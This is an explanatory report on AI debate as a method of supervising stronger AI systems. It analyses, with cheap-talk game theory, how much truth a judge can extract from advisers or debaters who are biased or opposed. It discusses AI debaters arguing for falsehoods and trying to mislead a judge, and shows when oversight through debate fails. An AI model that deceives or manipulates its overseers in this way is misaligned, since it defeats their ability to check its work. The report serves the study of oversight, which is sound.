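# How Much Truth a Judge Can Extract from Debaters with Opposed Interests

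## The judge, the debaters and what counts as information

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever has to check their work. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them wins. Suppose the judge must choose between answers A and B, and initially thinks A is 70% likely to be correct. One debater argues for A and the other for B. Both know the right answer, and each is rewarded only for winning. Without the debate, the judge would pick A and, if her estimate is accurate, be right in 70% of such cases. Listening to the debate helps her only if it raises her accuracy above 70%, and neither debater has a stake in whether it does.

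Economists studied this kind of problem long before there were such AI systems to supervise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one informed party who sends a signal to an uninformed party, whose action then determines both parties' payoffs. In the model's equilibria, the informed party in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. AI debate adds a second informed party whose interests oppose the first's.

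### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei first proposed training AI systems through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, and after training the developer can ask for an answer without a debate.

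Their running example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is ready to side with Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have thought the matter closed, because she did not know the fact that the next statement would supply. She never sees everything that bears on the two places. She sees one line of attack and reply, picked by two parties who each have every reason to look for the other's weak spot. (An analogy with complexity theory suggests that a judge with little computing time could settle very hard questions this way.)

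All this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, they hope that in every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They add that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. The rest of this report is about when the claim holds and why.

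In their own small first test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that could not otherwise see the image. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. Two features of the set-up helped the honest program considerably. The liar could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one, and it had to name its false digit before the first move. Without the second restriction, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

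Language models provide some evidence too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models persuaded a judge more often when they defended positions they already held, and presents this as support for the central claim. But in the same experiments, arguments against a model's own beliefs were rated higher in quality in pairwise comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lying is harder. A model's belief is also only a proxy for the truth, so a model that sincerely defends a false belief misleads the judge.

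In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In the case of A and B, as in the digit experiment, the sides are assigned, so one debater must always argue for a falsehood.

Debate began as a proposal and is now used to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model's judgement determines another's reward, and finds that extra rounds of argument help more when the judge is weaker. A weak judge here is one that cannot find the answer alone and can check only a small part of what the debaters say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before such a judge from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. Multi-agent debate raises different questions because its participants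 need not be competing to win.

### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

In the economic models, the *state* is the fact the judge wants to know, here which of the two answers is correct. A *sender* knows the state and speaks to a *receiver*, who does not know it and makes the decision. In a debate, the debaters are the senders and the judge is the receiver.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a job applicant to show that how much a listener can learn from a claim depends on what the speaker wants. A firm, Rayco, has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. Sally knows her own ability and Rayco does not. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If only her interests change, because the demanding job now pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high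 ability in either case and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Wolitzky (2024) breaks this into three conditions in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course. The sender uses only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver takes the action that is best for her, given what the message leads her to believe. Her beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the strategy the sender really uses, so she is never systematically fooled. Real judges may well fail to meet this last condition.

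A game can have several equilibria. When messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, one of these is always a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The debaters may as well talk at random if the judge ignores them, and she is right to ignore them if they do. She then picks A every time and is right 70% of the time. At the other extreme, in *full revelation*, she decides as if she knew the state. Even the Sally who wants the right job has a babbling equilibrium with Rayco, though Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in that case because people who share a language don't treat each other's words as noise for no reason. Since a babbling equilibrium always exists, finding one is no evidence against debate, and we need to find out whether the game also has a better one.

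### Two conflicts of interest

A debater's interests can differ from the judge's, and they can differ from the other debater's. It is easy to run these together.

In economics, a sender's *bias*, written *b*, is the distance between the decision the sender wants and the decision that is best for the receiver. A department head who always wants a budget somewhat above the right one has a small, steady bias. The bias of the debater for A changes with the truth. It always wants the verdict A, so it agrees with the judge when A is correct and wants the opposite verdict when B is correct.

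How far two senders' interests differ from each other is separate from how far they differ from the judge's. *A model of expertise*, an economic study of a decision maker with two perfectly informed advisers, considers advisers biased in the same direction or in opposite directions, and to different degrees. Two AI systems that one company has trained to recommend its products may both have interests far from the customer's but no conflict with each other. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' interests are completely opposed. When A and B are the only possible verdicts, exactly one debater always wants the verdict the judge would choose if she knew the truth, but she cannot tell which one.

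Experimenters isolate the effect of the second debater by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. The AI's interests still conflict with the judge's.

It also matters who can *commit*, meaning fix a rule in advance and keep to it. In the basic models of free talk, as Wolitzky notes, the receiver cannot commit to a rule for turning messages into decisions, nor the sender to a rule for what it will report. The people who run an AI debate may be able to commit the judge to a rule, since they write its instructions. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat the choice of that rule as the main problem.

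### Three kinds of message

Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. One debater says heads and the other says tails, and each could have said the same thing just as easily if the coin had landed the other way. This is *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free, non-binding and impossible to check, and that can be sent whatever the truth is.

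A *verifiable message* is one that a sender can send only if it is true. The sender can withhold it but not forge it, as with the pixels in the digit game. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between parties who hold such evidence brings out everything relevant. Heckett and Conitzer describe a common intuition about debate, that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments. This can be true only if the truth limits what each side can say, as it does when messages are verifiable but not with a hidden coin, where both sides have the same arguments.

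Most real claims fall somewhere between these two. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) assumes that lying lowers the sender's payoff, and that bigger lies lower it more. A number *k* scales this loss. At *k* = 0 the model is one of cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit lying disappears. He lists three reasons lying might lower the payoff: penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying records, and a plain dislike of lying.

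All three have rough counterparts in AI debate. The organisers can penalise a debater when a spot check exposes a false claim. Keeping an invented story consistent under questioning takes effort, and the effort may show. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had to guard against something like the dislike of lying in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Developers had trained the debater models to be truthful, and the experimenters worried that a model assigned the false side would drift towards its opponent's position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side. A debater trained purely to win might not need that instruction.

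One debate can contain every kind of information. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) use a program to test whether a debater's quotation matches the source text exactly. If it does, the judge can rely on the words being in the source, but the debater's claim about what they prove is still cheap talk.

How plausible the central claim is depends on what can be checked. If nothing can be checked, "my opponent is lying" is as easy to say as the lie, and the judge has no more reason to believe the accusation than the lie. But if the honest debater can produce a passage that the liar can't answer, refuting the lie may be much easier than telling it.

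### Measuring what the judge learns

The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy, which is how often the judge is right after the debate minus how often she would have been right on her prior belief alone. Carro and colleagues had people choose an answer before the debate and again after it, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is a gain of 16.3 points, even though the final accuracy is barely better than a coin toss. The low start was partly by design, since about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. A judge who reasons perfectly can never lose accuracy by listening, because she can always fall back on her prior, but real judges can lose accuracy, as some of the language models that judged in the same study did.

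The other measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which the transcript reduces the judge's uncertainty about the answer. For a question with two possible answers, a judge who gives one of them probability *p* has an uncertainty, in bits, of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy *H* of the judge's belief is 1 at 50%, 0.881 at 70% and 0 at certainty. Mutual information is *H* before the debate minus the average *H* after it, and it is zero when the debaters babble. Chen and colleagues use this measure and treat competitive debate as a cheap-talk game.

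The two measures can give different results. Suppose the judge starts with 70% confidence in A on each of 100 questions, and A is correct in 70 of them. The debater for A performs well in 50 debates, and A is correct in 40 of those. It performs badly in the other 50, and A is correct in 30. A judge who knows these frequencies moves to 80% after a good performance and to 60% after a bad one, so she gets some information from the transcript. But she picks A in both cases and is right 70 times out of 100, the same as she would be without the debate.

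*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the general reason. When the better of two actions changes at a cutoff belief, news is worth nothing for that decision unless it moves the belief across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, moving from 49% to 90% is worth a great deal, but moving from 51% to 90% is worth nothing.

Two more invented debates, again with a 70% prior and 100 questions, show how far apart the measures can get:

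| Debate | Judge's belief in A afterwards | Correct verdicts | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint hints | 80% in 50 debates, 60% in 50 | 70 | 0.035 bits |
| Occasional proof of A | 100% in 36 debates, 53% in 64 | 70 | 0.243 bits |
| Evidence for either side | 90% in 60 debates, 40% in 40 | 78 | 0.212 bits |

The debates with occasional proof of A carry more information than those with evidence for either side, yet they improve no verdicts. This contradicts two statements in the proofs of Chen and colleagues: that any positive amount of information lowers an ideal judge's error rate, and that her error rate falls steadily as information rises. They argue for the first statement by noting that some transcripts will leave the judge more certain than she was. But they overlook the transcripts that leave her less certain, which cancel the gain exactly in the case of the faint hints.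 The weaker statement that information cannot hurt an ideal judge still holds.

Both measures are valid by Frankel and Kamenica's definition, which requires a measure of information to match the value of news in some decision problem. Accuracy suits a judge who only has to return a verdict, while mutual information suits one who must state a probability and loses heavily for misplaced confidence. Mutual information also counts evidence that doesn't improve accuracy on its own but can when combined with other evidence. Suppose the judge of the faint hints hears a second debate on the same question, with a new pair of debaters whose performance is related to the first pair's only through the truth. If the debater for A does badly both times, the judge's belief in A drops from 70% to 60% and then to 49%, and she switches to B. Hearing both debates improves her accuracy by only about half a correct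 verdict per 100 questions, but one debate of this sort could not have improved it at all.

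## Theory: one biased adviser whose claims cannot be checked

The simplest case has one adviser who can offer only cheap talk, such as the department head with the small, steady bias. He knows how much his department needs next year, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1 million. The finance director has to set the budget without knowing that amount, and she wants to match it exactly. He always wants $25,000 more than the department needs, and she knows this.

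Apart from the dollar signs, this is the leading example of the model that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. The state $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

$$U_R = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\theta-b)^2,$$

so the receiver's ideal action is $\theta$ and the sender's is $\theta + b$. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. Because errors count by their square, a receiver who is unsure of the state does best by choosing its average, given what she has heard. With $1 million as the unit, the department head has $b = 1/40$.

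### Why the whole truth is not an equilibrium

Suppose the director believed whatever the head told her. A head who needed $400,000 would ask for $425,000 and get what he wanted. She might subtract $25,000 from every request, but then he would ask for $450,000. Any agreed code that gave each state its own message would have the same problem. The sender could send the message for the state $b$ higher than the true one and, except in the highest states, get its ideal action. So full revelation fails for any bias above zero.

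This depends on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If $b = 3/16$, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action misses the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But if $b$ is below 1/8, claiming the next state up overshoots the sender's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so honesty is an equilibrium.

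### Deriving the intervals

With a continuous state, the sender can convey only vaguer information in equilibrium. Suppose some messages lead to an action $a$ and others to a higher action $a'$. The sender prefers whichever is closer to $\theta + b$, which is $a$ in low states and $a'$ in high states. At one state in between, $t$, the sender is indifferent because $t + b$ lies halfway between the two actions. The states that lead to any one action therefore form an interval, and the receiver learns only which interval the state is in.

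The actions also have to stay well apart. The receiver takes action $a$ only in states below $t$, and $a$ is the average of those states, so it can't be above $t$. That puts $a$ at least $b$ below the halfway point $t + b$, and $a'$ the same distance above it. Neighbouring actions are thus at least $2b$ apart, and only a finite number of them fit between 0 and 1. (Wolitzky gives the proof for a wider class of preferences.)

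Call the boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. A receiver who learns that the state lies between two neighbouring boundaries chooses the midpoint. At each boundary $t_i$, the sender's ideal action has to be halfway between the midpoints on either side:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

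Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. A sender at a boundary would otherwise claim the interval above, but the extra length puts that interval's midpoint too high even for the sender.

The rest is arithmetic. If the first interval has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths are $\ell$, $\ell + 4b$, $\ell + 8b$ and so on, and they must add up to 1. So

$$N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1, \qquad \ell = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

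An equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists only if $\ell$ is positive, which means $2bN(N-1) < 1$. The largest $N$ that satisfies this is

$$N^* = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use this formula as a yardstick for eight language models in the sender's role, all of which revealed far more than the equilibrium allows.

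For the department head, $N^*$ is 4. The intervals have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the boundaries are at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In effect, he can tell the director that the need is under $100,000, between $100,000 and $300,000, between $300,000 and $600,000, or over $600,000, and she grants $50,000, $200,000, $450,000 or $800,000 respectively. A head who needs exactly $300,000 wants $325,000, which is halfway between the second and third grants, so he is indifferent between them. If he needs $310,000 he prefers the third, and if he needs $290,000 he prefers the second. In both cases he gets the grant he prefers by telling the truth.

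The adviser doesn't have to sound vague. He could name a figure to the dollar, picked at random from the right interval, and a director who understood what he was doing would learn just as much as if he had named the interval itself.

With a larger bias of $b = 1/9$, or about $111,000, at most two intervals are possible, and the boundary between them is at 5/18, or about $278,000. When $b$ is $1/4$ or more, even two intervals are impossible. To see why, suppose the head could say "low" or "high", with a boundary at $t$. The director would grant $t/2$ after "low" and $(1+t)/2$ after "high", and the halfway point between these is $1/4 + t/2$. A head at the boundary wants at least $t + 1/4$, which is past the halfway point, so he says "high". A head slightly below the boundary also says "high", though he is supposed to say "low". This happens wherever the boundary is put.

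The head and the director can still share some interests at that point. Say $b = 0.3$ and the department needs nothing. The head wants $300,000. The director, who has learned nothing, grants $500,000. Both would prefer $200,000, but in equilibrium no message can lead the director to grant that amount.

### What the receiver loses

The receiver's expected loss is the average squared distance between her action and the state. Inside an interval of length $\ell_i$ this is $\ell_i^2/12$, the variance of a uniform distribution, and the state falls in that interval with probability $\ell_i$. Her total loss is therefore the sum of $\ell_i^3/12$. Since the lengths average $1/N$ and rise in steps of $4b$, the sum comes to

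$$L = \frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is the loss she would have with $N$ equal intervals. The second is the loss added by making the intervals unequal enough to keep the sender honest. The last column below gives the square root of the total loss, in dollars, for the budget example.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
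| 1/40 | 4 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 | $91,000 |
| 1/9 | 2 | 5/18 | 0.0332 | $182,000 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 1/12 = 0.0833 | $289,000 |

Talking to the department head removes nine tenths of the director's loss, but her typical error is still $91,000, even though they disagree by only $25,000. For a small bias $b$, the loss is close to $b/3$, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss.

The head doesn't benefit from the director's ignorance either. His expected loss is hers plus $b^2$, as Wolitzky points out, so before he knows what his department needs, he too would like as much information as possible to reach her. The director would do better to let him set the budget. He would set it $25,000 higher than she wants every time, and her loss would be $b^2$, or 0.0006, instead of 0.0083. But in this model she cannot commit to accepting his choice, and once she can infer from it what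 the department needs, she will want to cut the budget.

### Many equilibria

Four intervals is the best the director can hope for, and nothing in the derivation guarantees it. With $b = 1/40$, smaller numbers of intervals meet all the same conditions:

| Intervals | Boundaries | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.0215 |
| 3 | 0.233, 0.567 | 0.0109 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |

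The equilibrium with one interval is babbling. Crawford and Sobel showed that, for a much wider class of preferences, an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. The theorem is right, but the original proof contained a mistake. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and a correct proof. According to Wolitzky, the mistake was in showing that if an equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists, one with $N-1$ does too. In the uniform-quadratic case this step is trivial because $2bN(N-1)$ gets smaller as $N$ does, so the numbers above do not depend on the faulty argument.

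Economists usually assume that the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals. The traditional reason is that, before the sender learns the state, both parties expect to do best in that equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this compelling, because the sender knows the state by the time it speaks, and senders in different states want different equilibria. For example, a head who needs $475,000 wants $500,000, which he gets if the parties babble, but he gets $450,000 with four intervals.

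They also object to calling the equilibrium with the most intervals the "most informative", because extra intervals don't simply subdivide the old ones. The equilibrium with two intervals has its boundary at 0.45, but the one with four has no boundary there. So an onlooker whose own decision depended on whether the department needs more than $450,000 would learn more from the equilibrium with two.

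The standard tools for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help here. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, any equilibrium outcome can also arise from an equilibrium in which the sender uses every available message, so there are no unsent messages for these tools to apply to.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel propose a different test, under which an equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would rather prove that he is in that state. A head whose department needs nothing still wants $25,000. If he could prove that it needs nothing, he would get nothing and miss his ideal by $25,000. In the equilibrium with three intervals he gets about $117,000 and misses by about $92,000, so he would rather have the proof. In the equilibrium with four he gets $50,000 and misses by $25,000, so proof would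 not help him. Only the equilibrium with four intervals passes. The head has no proof to offer, but Wolitzky remarks that it seems natural that somebody who always pushes upward would be believed when he admits to the lowest figure.

The test has some formal support. Chen, Kartik and Sobel derive it by adding to the game a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous, or a small cost of lying, and letting these shrink to zero. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, instead delete dominated strategies repeatedly, or let players keep adjusting their strategies to each other. Either method leaves only one equilibrium. Both approaches restrict attention to monotonic strategies, where a higher state never leads to a lower message. So the usual selection assumes at least a shared convention that bigger claims go with bigger states.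 People who speak the same language probably have one, but it is less obvious that two AI systems would develop one if they learned to communicate only by playing this game.

### The advocate who wants one verdict

The director can partly trust the department head because the head could end up with more than he wants. When the need is low, he doesn't want the director to think it is high. The debater for A wants the judge to choose A whatever the truth is, so he has no similar reason to hold back.

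Limiting the question to two answers should, if anything, help. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 and the receiver can choose any action in between. A sender with a bias below 1/2 will tell the truth, because in state 0 a claim of 1 would overshoot the sender's ideal action by more than the truth falls short of it. A mild bias therefore does no damage here, and the trouble comes from advocates having a strong one.

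Suppose the judge who thinks A is 70% likely now hears only a consultant for A, whose claims she can't check. One message would get her to choose A with probability 90%, and another with probability 40%. The consultant sends the first whether A or B is correct, since it wants the same verdict and the message works equally well in both cases. The verdict therefore cannot depend on the truth. She picks A, as she would have without the consultant.

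This argument holds even if the judge is not clever. A consultant that cares only about winning will send whichever message is most likely to persuade her, regardless of which answer is correct. A gullible judge who accepts its case for B is right only 30 times in 100. So if a consultant raises a judge's accuracy above what her prior alone would give, either its claims were not pure cheap talk or it was not doing everything it could to win.

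The judge's beliefs can still move a little in equilibrium. Faint hints like the earlier ones are possible because, if she picks A after either hint, the consultant has no reason to prefer one to the other. But these hints don't improve her verdicts. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, reach the same conclusion about a think tank that wants a lawmaker to pass a single reform: neither side can do better than with no information.

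### More than two outcomes

The think tank becomes useful when it has two reforms to talk about, even though its goal is just as fixed. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, one reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he keeps the status quo, regardless of which reform is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is the good one.

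If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. So its favourite recommendation has to be worth less. When reform 2 is good, the think tank recommends it. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two thirds of the time and reform 2 the other third. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then exactly 75% sure, since

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2 \times 1/3} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

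At 75% the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing, and he does each half the time. The think tank's expected payoff is then 1, the same as it gets for certain by recommending reform 1, because he always believes that recommendation, so the think tank has no reason to depart from this pattern.

In Wolitzky's version of the example, the lawmaker gets 1/3 from a good reform and −1 from a bad one. With no advice he keeps the status quo and gets 0. With this advice he gets 1/9 on average, all of it from the cases where he hears "reform 1". If he knew the truth he would get 1/3, so the advice gives him a third of the value of full information.

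A third outcome is not enough by itself, though. Suppose the judge of A and B could also declare the debate undecided, and the consultant for A ranked that verdict between the other two. The consultant would still do better the more the judge believed in A, so it would want to raise her belief as high as possible whatever the truth was. The lawmaker's case is different because when he is unsure, he chooses the status quo, which the think tank likes least. The think tank would rather have him confident in reform 1 than undecided, so it can gain from telling him the truth.

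### More than one dimension

A salesperson who wants a sale but doesn't care which product the customer buys is in a similar position. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) give her two products, and the value of each to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer also has an alternative to buying, whose value is drawn the same way and known only to him. If she says nothing, he expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If she tells him which is better, he expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. Either recommendation is equally likely to lead to a sale, so she has no reason to recommend the worse product. Her advice raises the customer's expected payoff from 0.625 to 0.722, and he would get 0.75 if he knew both products' values.

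They prove that something like this is nearly always possible when the state has two or more dimensions, even if the adviser cares much more about one dimension than another. Suppose the possible states form a square, divided by a line through the middle. The adviser reports which side of the line the truth is on, and the listener revises her estimates accordingly. The adviser will probably prefer one of the reports. Rotating the line through half a turn swaps the two sides, which reverses the adviser's preference. The strength of that preference varies smoothly with the angle, so at some angle in between the adviser has no preference and can report truthfully. With one dimension, a point separates "low" from "high" and there is nothing to rotate, so an adviser who always wants a higher estimate always prefers to say "high".

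The listener can learn only a limited amount this way. If the adviser's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, the adviser can reveal almost everything about the state except that sum, and the listener's estimate of the sum never changes. Suppose a judge's verdict for A depended on the combined strength of two arguments, and the consultant for A wanted her to think this strength was as high as possible. The consultant could credibly tell her which argument was stronger, but her estimate of their combined strength, which she needs for the verdict, would not change.

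Such talk can even leave a panel of judges worse off. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a defence attorney facing two kinds of juror. One cares whether the defendant is technically guilty, and the other cares whether he deserves punishment. The court convicts only if both agree. The attorney can admit weakness on one point while stressing the other. In the simplest version, this lowers the chance of conviction from 25% to about 22%, whichever point he stresses. Each juror would benefit from the information if he decided alone, but together they are worse off on average, because when one switches to acquittal, the other loses convictions he would have wanted.

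Wolitzky doubts how robust these equilibria are. The department head has a reason to tell the truth in every state except those exactly on a boundary. The salesperson is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a small secret commission on one product would make her recommend it every time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh offer a partial answer. If the customer knows about the commission, he can allow for it. If he doesn't, some communication is still possible when her preferences are unlikely enough to differ from what he expects, or when she knows about more products than there are possible kinds of salesperson.

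## Theory: two opposed advisers whose claims cannot be checked

A finance director who doubts the department head can also ask somebody else. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan work out when this helps her. Their two advisers speak in turn, so the second hears what the first says. The setup is otherwise the same as in the budget example.

If both advisers are biased in the same direction, the director does no better than she would with the less biased one alone. Suppose the head wants $25,000 more than the department needs, and his deputy, who speaks second, wants about $111,000 more. In one equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan describe, their advice divides the range of possible needs at about $6,000, $122,000 and $339,000. The director's expected loss is then 0.0251, whereas consulting the head alone could reduce it to 0.0083.

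She can't reliably stop the two from exaggerating by always granting the lower of their requests. If they report at the same time, honesty is an equilibrium, because neither can raise the grant while the other is honest. But if the deputy hears the head's request first, the head can safely add $25,000, knowing that the deputy wants even more and won't request less. Simultaneous reports don't help much either if the two can meet beforehand and agree to add the same small amount.

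### An opponent who can object

In the next case, a controller replaces the deputy. The controller wants to grant $200,000 less than the department needs, and the head wants $200,000 more than it needs. The controller names a figure first. The head either accepts it or objects and names a figure at least $400,000 higher. The director grants the head's figure if the head objects, and the controller's figure otherwise.

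Say the department needs $300,000, the controller wants it to get $100,000, and the head wants $500,000. If the controller claims that the need is $200,000, the head can accept that figure or demand at least $600,000. He demands $600,000, because it is only $100,000 from his ideal, while $200,000 is $300,000 away. The grant is then twice what it would have been had the controller told the truth. If the controller reports $300,000, the head gains nothing by objecting, because the least he could demand, $700,000, is as far from his ideal as $300,000 is. So the controller reports honestly and the head accepts the figure. The minimum jump of $400,000 is twice the head's bias, which makes it worthwhile for him to object to any understatement but not to the truth.

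The threat fails near the top of the range. If the controller says $700,000, the head cannot credibly name a figure $400,000 higher, because the director knows that the need is never above $1 million. If she accepted objections that named a smaller increase, the head would object to true reports too. So when the need is above $600,000, the controller says only that it is above $600,000, and the director grants $800,000.

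If the head's bias is $b$ and the controller's is equally large, the top $2b$ of the range stays hidden, and the expected loss is $(2b)^3/12$. For $b = 0.2$ the loss is 0.0053, a typical error of $73,000, compared with 0.0608 and $247,000 with either adviser alone. At $b = 0.3$ neither adviser would reveal anything alone, but together they reveal every state below 0.4. At $b = 1/2$ the hidden part covers the whole range, and two such extremists reveal nothing in any equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan also find no benefit in consulting both advisers if an extremist speaks last.

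The reason lies in how much the advisers have in common. The head's payoff can be split up as

$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 = -(a-\theta)^2 + 2b(a-\theta) - b^2.$$

The first term is the director's payoff, which is also part of the controller's payoff. The second term is the head's preference for a higher budget, and it has the opposite sign for the controller. The larger the bias, the less the shared term counts. A head with a bias of 0.2 would rather have the right budget than one that is $500,000 too high, so the controller can safely be honest with him. If his bias is above 1/2, he prefers every figure above the truth to the truth.

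### The right of reply

If each adviser speaks only once, the two can never reveal everything. In the version of their paper published in 2001, Krishna and Morgan let the first adviser answer the second, which makes full revelation possible. The rebuttal helps because the head can make a credible threat when the need is low and the controller can make one when it is high, and with two rounds, whichever of them can make the threat can speak last.

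Here is a way to do this with biases of $200,000 each. If the controller names a figure below $500,000, everything goes as before. If he says "at least $500,000", the head names the figure, which is final if it is $500,000 or less. If the head names a higher figure, the controller can accept it or reply with one at least $400,000 lower.

Suppose the need is $700,000 and the head claims $800,000. The controller, who wants $500,000, replies with $400,000, so exaggerating costs the head $300,000. If the head says $700,000, the controller's best reply is $300,000, which is no closer to what he wants, so he accepts. The controller can't profit by falsely calling a low need high, either. If the department needs $300,000 and the controller says "at least $500,000", the head names $500,000, which is exactly what he wants, and that figure stands. The director therefore learns the exact need, whatever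 it is. This scheme requires room for both threats, so the two biases can add up to at most half the range.

Political scientists had already met a similar problem in legislatures. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a chamber would ever adopt a closed rule, under which it can't amend a committee's proposal and must choose between that and the status quo. They argued that a single committee reveals more, and has more reason to become informed, under this rule. In 1989 they studied two committees with opposed biases. They described an equilibrium in which some information stays hidden under the open rule, which leaves the chamber free to do what it likes. Krishna and Morgan replied in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) that the open rule also allows full efficiency when the committees are opposed, while the closed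 rule never does. So whether a chamber should restrict itself depends on which equilibrium its members reach, and *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* acknowledges that theory alone cannot settle this.

### When one debater's gain is the other's loss

The head and the controller both dislike a wildly wrong budget. Two debaters who are rewarded only for winning share no such interest, and a judge can learn much less from them.

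Suppose both debaters know whether A or B is correct, and each can send any message without penalty in either case. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn the transcript into a verdict, the debater for A wants to make a verdict of A as likely as possible, and the debater for B wants to make it as unlikely as possible. Their messages affect the verdict in the same way whichever answer is correct, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases.

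By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a value $v$ (as long as the number of possible messages and rounds is finite). The debater for A has a strategy that wins with probability at least $v$ whatever its opponent does, and the debater for B has one that holds A's chance to at most $v$. If A is right, then in equilibrium A must win with probability exactly $v$, since otherwise one of the debaters would switch to its safe strategy. The same holds, with the same $v$, if B is right:

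$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A is right}) = P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{B is right}) = v.$$

A judge who initially gives A a probability of $p$ is therefore right with probability

$$pv + (1-p)(1-v),$$

which is never more than the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. For the judge who starts at 70%, it is $0.3 + 0.4v$, so she can't do better than the 70% she would get without listening.

The derivation holds for any rule the judge uses, so the bound is the same whether she is gullible or follows a rule that a designer chose carefully and committed her to. Adding rounds or asking a question with many sub-issues doesn't help, because the debaters are still playing one game with one value. So if the debate is cheap talk and both sides know the answer, adding an opponent to a consultancy gives the judge no better verdicts than the consultant alone. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also list zero-sum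 games among those in which cheap talk conveys nothing, but that is a separate, more obvious case, in which the sender's gain is the receiver's loss.

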